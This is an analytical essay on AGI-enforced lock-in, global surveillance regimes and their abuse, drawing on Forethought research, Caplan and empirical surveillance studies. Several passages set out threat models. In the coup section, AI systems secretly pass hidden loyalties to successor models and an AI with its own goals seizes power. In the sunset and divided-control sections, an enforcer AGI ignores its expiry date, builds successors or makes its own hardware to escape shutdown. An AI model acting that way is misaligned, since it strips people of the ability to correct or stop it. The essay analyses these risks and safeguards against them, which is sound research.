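*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that an enforcement system could become permanent. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the paper, a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run fate was uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards. A feature can be locked in even if it could still be changed, as when a ruler could repeal a law but almost certainly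 never will.

### What has ended regimes so far

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four things that can weaken or end an institution: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change, and internal rebellion. Foreign armies, for example, ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A coup may start in the army or the security services, or succeed because they do not intervene.

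The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that totalitarian states were most vulnerable when a leader died. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that Stalin and Mao ruled until their deaths, and that Communist rule was very secure even while they were starving millions. Their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan concludes that these regimes could have lasted much longer if the ruling parties had promoted only hardliners. He admits that there are few cases to learn from, and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one case.

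An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that death matters less. He found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both findings could be right if most dictators lose power in other ways before they grow old, while Stalin and Mao had already made a coup very unlikely. Abolishing old age would then mainly help dictators whose armies could not rebel.

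### The arithmetic of persistence

If a system has the same chance $h$ of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving $t$ years is $(1-h)^t$. Its median life is

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-h)}\approx\frac{0.693}{h}.$$

| Yearly chance of collapse | Median life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% |
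| 0.00007% | about 1 million years | 99.9% |

A median life of a million years therefore requires a yearly risk about 14,000 times smaller than 1%. Removing most of the causes of collapse would not be enough. If invasion, succession, social change and rebellion each contributed a quarter of a 1% yearly risk, eliminating three of them would extend a government's median life from 69 years to only about 277.

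Nobody knows how likely a system that does not exist yet would be to end in a given year, and this uncertainty can greatly increase its expected lifespan. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the yearly risk is 1% and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The median lifespan is still about 70 years, but the average is about 10,000 years, almost all of it due to the unlikely case. So someone who thinks permanence is unlikely can still consider it the most important risk of building the system.

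### How AGI could remove the causes of collapse

An AGI-based system could preserve its rules almost perfectly. Computers can store several copies of the same data, compare them and correct any that differ. If each of three copies of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, the chance that a majority vote gets the bit wrong is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred quadrillion.

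A fire or an earthquake damages many bits at once, so the system would also keep complete copies of its software and records in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues note that asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun. Nuclear-powered machines could survive that.

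Loyal AI staff would remove most of the danger of rebellion. Past rulers needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom could refuse to work or join a coup. If AI systems that shared the government's goals did all these jobs, a strike would achieve nothing, and a rebel would have to defeat an army that nobody could win over.

The AI staff could also watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware with about the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, one AI watcher for each of 8.2 billion people, day and night, would cost about $720 trillion a year, or six times world output. They add that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years of such declines, the watchers would cost between 2% and about 100% of world output. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant government would need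 to watch so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for space.

New technology has also changed societies by favouring different values. A government with an overwhelming lead in wealth and weapons would have little to fear from such changes and could ban any research that worried it. Other countries could still intervene unless the system covered the whole world or defence became much easier than attack.

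Even perfectly preserved rules would need interpretation, because people would face situations that the founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving a mind that can answer questions about what the rules mean. It might be an emulation of a founder, or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted. When a hard case came up, officials would start the mind from its saved state, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. The mind would have had no experiences since it was saved that might have changed its values. Officials could also start several copies and present the evidence to each in a different order, to check that the order did not change the ruling.

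### AGI-enforced constitutions and treaties

The philosopher William MacAskill turns these ideas into a plan for a constitution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could:

1. build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
2. let the AGI run the country, or design all police and military AI systems to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI;
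3. store copies of the AGI in several places;
4. regularly restart the original AGI to check that the working versions have kept its goal as they learned.

MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's police and military AI systems all obeyed it. They would need to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably. MacAskill expects both sides to want some such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones.

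A system could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. At each stage, its leaders would only have to plan for the next period. If each period carried a 5% risk of collapse, the government would have a 42% chance of surviving seventeen periods, which would cover more than a million years. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it fairly likely that events in people's lifetimes will have extremely long-lasting effects.

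### A world without outside rivals

National dictatorships face a dilemma that a world government would escape. Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A regime can close its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, to keep its future leaders from making such comparisons. But it then misses out on foreign ideas and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could stagnate for centuries without facing this threat.

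A much narrower enforcement system would also remove useful comparisons between countries. If one country bans a line of biological research, its citizens can judge whether the ban was necessary by seeing whether the countries that allow the research cure diseases or suffer disasters. Nobody could make that comparison if every country banned it.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would have made totalitarian rule last longer, because fear already kept most people obedient and the threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify these sceptics, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive. AI staff could have the same effect as the tests, since a ruler could choose their goals.

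He estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
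| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan bases these figures on his reading of twentieth-century history, and none of his assumptions concerns AI. He calls the exercise guesswork and gives the figures so that other people can see exactly where they disagree. Together, his 5% and 25% figures imply that he put the chance of a single world state at 20% or less. By his estimates, lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely under such a state as in a world that keeps all its countries.

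Caplan thinks a narrow agency set up to enforce a treaty could grow into a government, although enforcement would not necessarily merge countries. A world environmental agency with enough power to achieve its aims would run much of its members' domestic policy. An agency that controlled every country's AI chips could expand in the same way. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, because international inspectors might search them for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan replies that Wright considers only the best case, in which the authority that employs the inspectors never becomes a worse threat than the anthrax.

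Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger was what it might become once no free countries remained outside it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that totalitarians could capture agencies created to monitor dangerous technology, though it does not consider such outcomes particularly likely.

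### The case for permanence

A ban on a weapon that could end civilisation may fail if it lapses even once. If governments had to renew the ban every 20 years and had a 95% chance of doing so each time, the chance that it would stay in force for 1,000 years would be less than 8%. Finnveden and colleagues add that people might want to protect basic human rights for a very long time, and that stopping anyone from locking in bad values may require some permanent safeguards.

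Leaving everything open to change would not ensure that people chose their future either. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition may decide the future unless there is a world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders. One of his examples is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die, although most people would probably not have chosen this outcome.

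A permanent enforcement system could preserve its founders' moral mistakes. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until then. Madison owned slaves, so an AGI that asked a preserved Madison to decide hard cases would have kept his moral blind spots along with his principles. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who do not simply inherit their parents' views, and he warns that that progress could end if people designed their successors to agree with them.

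A good rule can also become a bad one when circumstances change. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space. If astronomers discovered a large asteroid heading for Earth, a nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect it in time. Governments today could agree to ignore the treaty, but an enforcer that allowed no exceptions would stop the launch.

People often defend precautionary bans by arguing that a ban can be lifted later but a catastrophe cannot be undone. This argument does not apply to a permanent ban. Permanence is therefore easiest to justify for a rule against one clearly defined act that almost nobody could ever have a good reason to commit, such as releasing a germ designed to kill billions, and much harder to justify for a whole constitution or moral code. Finnveden and colleagues propose a compromise in which an institution resists all changes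 except those made through processes its founders approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

### Doubts about whether it would last

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and defeating opponents solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because such a society could stop all technological and social change. They think there is at least a 20% chance that a society could be made to last a trillion years.

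Error correction keeps stored data the same, but a system that learns can still change through experience. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions that new experiences can alter. If AGI is similar, the enforcement system could restart its AI copies often, have less experienced copies supervise the others, and settle important questions by majority vote. A vote would correct random drift in individual copies, but not a change caused by an argument that persuaded every copy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such arguments and, in the extreme, halt philosophy altogether. This might preserve the rule, but it would also stop people from finding out that the rule was wrong.

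Preserved minds might not settle disputes over interpretation. Suppose a constitution gives each person one vote, and a century later someone makes a million emulations of herself. The founders never considered whether copies could vote. An emulated judge saved at the founding and restarted to decide the case would have to learn a century of history from other people's summaries, and those summaries might determine the ruling. Officials could give different summaries to different copies of the judge, but the copies might then disagree. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, but in this case every option affects who governs.

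As with teams of identical inspectors, extra copies would not protect the system from a failure that affected them all. If a software fault had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of disabling every data centre, the system's median life would be about 6,900 years, however many centres it had. Finnveden and colleagues are especially unsure about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a centralised world. If the original software had a flaw, error correction would preserve it in every copy.

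Several enforcers with conflicting goals might also fight. A reader commenting on *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of an essay by MacAskill, asks whether natural selection would then determine which of them survived. MacAskill writes in the essay that each could hold its own territory indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack, but that the future would stay much less predictable if attack were easier.

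These doubts are stronger for a system meant to last a million years than for one meant to last a few centuries, and even a few centuries under a bad rule would be harmful. If the system failed, people would not necessarily regain control. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers cannot make AGI share their goals, AI systems with other goals will probably rule the world.

### Sunset clauses

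In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep humanity's options open. A commitment with a sunset clause ends on a fixed date unless the parties renew it.

A fixed expiry date can weaken a treaty that relies on the threat of collapse. In the earlier example, a government would receive 20 a year by cheating and 3 by complying. If detection takes a year, the government gains by cheating at any time in the treaty's last 28 years, because it would lose too few years of compliance benefits when the treaty collapsed. A 25-year treaty would therefore not hold even at the start. An enforcer that physically blocked violations would solve this problem, but it might also be able to block its own expiry.

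An AGI whose goal was to maintain a ban would have the same reason to ignore an expiry date as the AI Nanny would have to prevent an off switch, so its designers would have to build it to stop on its own. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, suggests building AI systems that restart regularly or gradually stop working, so that they give up control at set intervals. The group concedes that this would fail if a system could change its own design. An enforcer that controlled chip factories could also build a successor with no expiry date. A sunset clause would therefore work only if the machine stopped unless people renewed it, people still controlled something it needed, and the expiry date came before it had secured its own renewal.

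### Amendment rules

Designers could instead give the enforcer a goal that includes a procedure for changing the rules. For example, the AGI would enforce a weapons ban until a large majority voted to amend it, then enforce the new version. Finnveden and colleagues think a system could prevent revolutions and still let people change it by voting.

An amendment rule could still work under an enforcer with the power to block repeal, provided that the AGI really had the intended goal. But a government could follow the rule exactly while making sure that nobody ever used it. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might design a population that supports the regime, making surveillance unnecessary. An enforcer that censored dangerous ideas could also suppress a campaign for repeal before it won many supporters. An amendment rule therefore needs free debate, voters whom the enforcer did not select,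 and a vote count that it does not control.

### Divided control

Several governments could each hold a key that the system needs to keep running. Suppose it needs keys from all ten governments every year, and each government has a 1% chance of refusing. The system then has almost a 10% chance of stopping each year and a median life of about seven years. If any six keys were enough and the governments decided independently, it would stop about once in 40 million years. In practice, their decisions would not be independent. Stopping the system matters most after a serious abuse, which might lead five governments to refuse at once.

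Divided control would be harder for an enforcer to defeat than a date or a voting rule, because the governments could withhold electricity, chips or spare parts as well as keys. But the enforcer could overcome this if it learned to produce its own power and hardware. If all ten governments also ran their ministries on the same AI model, they might no longer be able to act separately. To keep the option of repeal, they would need enough independent power to stop the enforcer, and a government with that much power might also be able to break the ban.

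## Capture and abuse by those who run the system

The operators of an enforcement system could do great harm long before it became permanent by using it for purposes nobody had agreed to. Often they would only need to change the list of things to look for, because cameras and software that can find someone growing a forbidden virus can also find someone printing leaflets.

### How the purpose drifts

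Function creep is the gradual extension of a tool to purposes beyond the one that justified it. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace the contacts of people with Covid-19. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes such as murder and terrorism. Many people would accept using the data for such crimes, which is partly why function creep is hard to resist.

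The Chinese city of Zhengzhou used health codes on people's phones to restrict the movements of anyone who might have COVID-19. In June 2022, officials turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red after some of them had gathered to protest about frozen savings. The officials entered false information and did not need to alter the software, so an inspector who examined only the software would have found nothing wrong. The authorities later punished five officials.

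Operators can also abuse a system by choosing whom to punish, without adding any offences to its list. Suppose a treaty on dangerous biology comes with detailed rules on record-keeping, and even a careful laboratory has a 5% chance of breaking one of them in any month. After five years, about 95% of careful laboratories will have broken at least one. If a machine has recorded every lapse, an official can close almost any laboratory that has annoyed the government and truthfully say that it broke the rules. Governments already hold legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025), and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

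Inspected states have feared espionage more than any other abuse, sometimes with good reason. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Saddam Hussein's government had obstructed inspectors partly because it expected such spying. Once an inspectorate has spied on one state, every state it later tries to inspect has an excuse to keep inspectors out.

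### Staff who can refuse

Davidson and colleagues argue that rulers' need for human staff has been a crucial check on power, and that loyal AI would remove that need. Soldiers often refuse to join coups, and employees expose their companies' wrongdoing. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, President Nixon ordered the US attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped force Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

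Human refusal is the strongest check on abuse when a plan needs many people at once. If a plot depends on 100 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI model replace the officers and the model has the same 5% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same decision, so the chance that they all go along is about 95%. The plotter can also test a copy in private and retrain the model if it refuses, which is safer than rehearsing a coup with generals.

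Human refusal to carry out orders has often failed as a check on abuse, and dictators have found plenty of people willing to shoot protesters or inform on their neighbours. An AI officer might be a better safeguard than a human one, because nobody could threaten its family. Whether AI staff would weaken the check depends on who decides which orders they refuse, and the leaders of an enforcement agency would have an obvious interest in deciding that themselves.

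### From enforcer to ruler

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They mean systems far more capable than today's, which surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

AI staff might be openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders from him. Loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors until some of them were running an army. A few people might also have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, hack the armed forces or design new weapons.

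Davidson and colleagues expect the biggest AI company of 2030 to have computers capable of about $10^{23}$ operations a second, and they cite estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of the AI. A plotter might not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

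An agency built to enforce a worldwide agreement would start with much of what a plot to seize power requires, including surveillance data on possible opponents, AI police, and legal grounds to stop anyone else from building rival systems. An agreement that restricts advanced AI could give one authority exclusive access to it by putting that authority in charge of the only permitted project. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of a treaty against superintelligence would say that it is necessary. A treaty that halts everyone's research is safer in this respect than one that lets a single international laboratory continue.

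These scenarios show how a coup might happen, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely any of them is. A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. An AI with its own goals could therefore take over instead, which would help neither the plotter nor his opponents.

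### Facial recognition and protest in China

Evidence on how surveillance affects political control comes from much less powerful technology. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition AI. When unrest rose in a prefecture (the level of government below a province), its police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI the next quarter.

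This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street and which no police department chooses. They predicted unrest from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI. With every quantity measured in standard deviations, they estimated the effect of such weather on unrest at about

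$$0.92-0.23A,$$

where $A$ is the local stock of police AI. One standard deviation more AI therefore cut the effect by a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

Well-run local governments might both buy more technology and have fewer protests. To test this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought, and found no significant effect on unrest. That supports their explanation that police AI reduces unrest, although they could not assign police AI to places at random. The standard error of their main estimate is also about half the estimate, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half.

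Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. With fewer patrol officers, fewer people could refuse to break up a protest, though Beraja and colleagues did not study refusals.

These results are useful mainly as evidence about abuse, because they show that police can use technology they buy for public security to reduce protest. The worldwide system in Bostrom's proposal would contain far more cameras and far better software. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their results also provide little evidence about how well a global system would find one person working alone in a laboratory, since a protest needs a crowd in a public place.

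### Who buys the equipment

The Chinese contracts also strengthened the companies that won them. Two years after its first contract with police in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,636 surveillance AI deals made between 2008 and 2021, in which firms from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. Chinese firms made 250 of the sales and American firms made 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technology. American exports showed no such pattern.

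Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, but not more of other advanced technologies. Mature democracies showed no similar increase. The purchases also coincided with less fair elections and other signs of weakening institutions. This does not prove that the equipment weakened them, because a government that is dismantling democracy may buy cameras as part of that effort.

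The data come mostly from company announcements and news reports, so secret sales are missing, and a contract does not show how the buyer used the equipment. Among the hundred biggest economies, the average mature democracy made 18 purchase deals, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made between eight and nine. Even so, a treaty that required every government to monitor its population would give surveillance equipment to rulers who already seek it when people protest, along with a respectable reason to install it. The treaty might also pay for the equipment.

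### How people behave when they know they are watched

Surveillance can do damage even when it leads to no arrests. The East German secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s these informers made up about 1% of the population. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines whether places with more informers still differed from places with fewer after the regime fell.

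The Stasi might have recruited more informers in places where people already distrusted the state. To account for this, Lichter and colleagues compared counties on either side of East German district borders. Each district's Stasi office chose its own approach, so the density of informers could change sharply at a border. Little else should have changed there, because the districts had no power to make laws and the central government decided most other policies. Lichter and colleagues also used the average informer density in the rest of a county's district to isolate the part of the county's density that came from the district office's strategy.

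The study found that increasing the density of informers by one standard deviation, or more than a third of the average, lowered people's trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also reduced monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People were less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote. The 2021 journal version also reports persistently lower trust.

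No part of East Germany was free of informers, so these figures only compare heavily watched places with slightly less watched ones. They cannot be used to measure the total harm surveillance did to the country. A global network of cameras might also damage friendships less than informers did, because neighbours would not have to suspect one another of writing the reports. That advantage would disappear if citizens were asked to review recordings, as Bostrom suggests.

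People may also avoid legal activities that could make them look suspicious, which lawyers call a chilling effect. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) looked for this effect in Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The study covered 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports that traffic fell by nearly 30%, and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

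A comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of Snowden's revelations from that of other events. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with wars and attacks, and Penney discusses how such events interact with chilling effects. We also cannot tell from traffic figures whether people lost interest or read about the same subjects elsewhere. But the NSA had been collecting data long before June 2013, so if surveillance explains the fall, readers were responding to the news about it, and everyone would know about a worldwide system. Some of the avoidance would be intended, since the system must make plotters afraid of looking suspicious in order to deter them. It would also frighten students, journalists and people who want to understand the weapons that the system exists to prevent.

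### Language models as watchers

Facial recognition can identify a person in a crowd, but someone still has to work out what the person believes. Language models greatly reduce this work because they can read messages, posts and police files. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked ChatGPT to help plan surveillance tools. One user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by "high-risk" Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority. The request does not prove that anyone built the system. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so it would not detect similar requests from governments that run open-weight models on their own computers.

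Democracies have begun to use similar methods. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, and to revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The phrase "appeared to support" was open to broad interpretation by the software and its users, and people who feared losing a visa had a strong reason to stop posting about the war in Gaza at all.

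A dispute in 2026 tested whether a supplier could limit such uses. Anthropic's contract to supply its Claude models to the US defence department excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance, but wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow this in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

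The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The episode shows that a company can publicly refuse a government and draw attention to the issue, as Nixon's attorney general did. It also shows how quickly a government can switch to another supplier, so a safeguard that depends on one company's willingness to refuse is weak unless its competitors insist on the same limits. The episode does not show that the department was conducting or planning mass surveillance with Claude.

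### Powers held in reserve

Bostrom's idea of building a surveillance system early and leaving most of it switched off is an example of what he, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn call "conditional stabilization" in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. A society would prepare the means of strict control, such as a singleton or intensive worldwide surveillance, but use them only if it could not otherwise avoid a catastrophe. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn consider the ability to stabilise the world valuable even if nobody ever needs it.

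Bostrom acknowledges the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a would-be dictator only has to switch the system on. William Binney, a former NSA official, used a similar phrase about American surveillance in 2012.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each year there is a 0.1% chance of an emergency that only the reserve system could stop, and a 0.5% chance that someone switches it on to seize power. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such emergency is about 5%, and of at least one such abuse about 22%. The system could still be worth building if the emergency would kill billions and people could later recover from the abuse, but not if the abuse lasted indefinitely. Nobody has good evidence for either probability, and the officials who propose such systems are likely to underestimate the chance of abuse.

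The risk of abuse also depends on how quickly the system can start. If it needed six months of visible work, such as handing out sensors and connecting data centres, courts, voters and foreign governments would have time to object. But a system that slow would be useless against a weapon that someone could build next week. Governments could reduce the risk of abuse by keeping plans, spare parts and trained staff ready without installing sensors in people's homes. This would suit threats that give some warning, such as a new technique that still takes a skilled team months to copy.

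### Safeguards against the operators

Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information needed for a particular task. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar rules for military AI. No single person should control enough of it to stage a coup, important orders should need approval from several senior officials, and armies should buy systems from more than one developer. Each safeguard guards against some abuses but not others.

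| Safeguard | Abuse it would best prevent | Abuse it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keys held by several governments | One government adding offences or starting the system alone | Anything that all the key-holders want |
| Audits of the operators | Private snooping, selective enforcement, hidden loyalties | Misuse that auditors cannot recognise or have no power to stop |
| Citizens recording officials | Violence and bribery in public places | Secret searches of a database |
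| Equipment with one narrow use | New lists of offences, much espionage | False data, selective punishment for the one offence it detects |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Coups and openly illegal arrests | Abuse that the law permits |

Having rival governments hold the keys would protect strongly against espionage, because no government would agree to let its rivals read its secrets. It would give less protection to people whom every government dislikes. For example, ten governments that agree on little else might all be willing to add campaigners against the surveillance system to its list of targets.

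Random audits can easily miss rare abuse. If operators run a million searches a year and 100 are abusive, an auditor who checks 1,000 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding one. It would be more effective to check every search that concerns a judge, a journalist or an operator's former partner. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general listed twelve cases over a decade in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance powers, some to spy on lovers. Several were discovered only because the employee confessed. To catch selective enforcement, auditors would also have to see the violations that officials chose to ignore. An audit might have exposed the false health codes in Zhengzhou, because the protesters' red codes did not match their medical records.

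Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to check AI models, their training data and their training code for hidden loyalties. They warn that these audits could fail if the auditors' own AI were much weaker than the developer's. Some safeguards, such as terms in supplier contracts, might survive a hostile leader because a government cannot change them by itself. Davidson and colleagues expect that many potential plotters would act only if an easy chance arose, in which case even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some coups.

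The engineer Steve Mann proposed that ordinary people watch the authorities in return, which he called "sousveillance", or watching from below. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin imagined two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin preferred the second because officials there could not easily hide misconduct.

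Citizens with phones have exposed a great deal of police violence that officers had denied. But the security expert Bruce Schneier has objected that equal access to information does not give people equal power, since a police officer can arrest a citizen over what he learns about her, while she can do little with what she learns about him. Brin's second city would also help stalkers find their victims and plotters avoid the police. For a weapons treaty, it would make more sense to make the operators' conduct public and keep most of the recordings closed.

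Narrow equipment is the best protection against function creep. A radiation detector at a port can reveal smuggled plutonium, but no change of policy will make it record a conversation. A camera with software that looks only for plutonium flasks is much less safe, because an update can give it a new target. Inspectors that report only violations have the same weakness if their operators can change what they look for. But the easiest weapons to make, which provide the strongest argument for surveillance, may have no distinctive signal for a narrow sensor to detect.

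AI that refuses unlawful orders would restore some of the check that human staff have provided, especially against a sudden coup. Davidson and colleagues would also have AI developers log how staff use their systems and forbid the systems to help anyone insert secret loyalties, since inserting them may be legal at present. But an AI that refused only unlawful orders would still help compile the purchased records that Amodei described. A government with a majority in parliament could also legalize new forms of persecution before ordering them. And in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each claim that the law is on their side, the AI would have to choose between them, probably using only the facts its operators let it see.

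## Consent, contestation and the loss of legitimacy

An enforcement system could lack the right to be obeyed even if it worked perfectly and its operators were honest. Suppose a man ends burglary in his street by searching his neighbours' houses every night, and he steals nothing and tells nobody what he saw. The neighbours are safer, but most would say he had no right to search their houses.

Legitimacy is an authority's right to rule, which is different from its power to rule and from the public's belief in that right. Supporters of a global enforcement system could argue that it is legitimate because states consented to it, it follows fair procedures, or it produces good results. Each argument is harder to defend when the system monitors ordinary people rather than governments.

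### Governments that sign for their people

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, and it is void if obtained by an unlawful threat of force. Consent works well for a missile treaty because the government that signs it also owns the missiles, but a surveillance treaty mainly restricts citizens. A dictator who signs one can hardly give foreign inspectors a right to watch his people, since he arguably has no such right himself.

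An elected government has a better claim to speak for its people than an unelected one, but many of them will have voted against it, and others will be born after it signs the agreement. Under an ordinary treaty, later voters can elect a government that withdraws. They would lose this option if the enforcement system became permanent.

Some philosophers have argued that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its territory. In 1748 David Hume objected that this is like saying a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. People who dislike their government today can sometimes move abroad, but a worldwide system would leave them nowhere to go.

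Political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that the consent of states is not enough, partly because many governments do not represent their people. They still require the continuing consent of democratic states, along with respect for basic human rights and openness to outside criticism. Requiring every state to agree would very likely leave a gap in the system. Even if each of the United Nations' 193 members had an independent 99% chance of signing, there would be only about a 14% chance that all of them signed.

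### A hearing for the accused

In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or answer it. States had accepted the Council's powers by joining the United Nations, but their consent gave Kadi no chance to defend himself. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measure against him, partly because it violated his right to be heard. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings.

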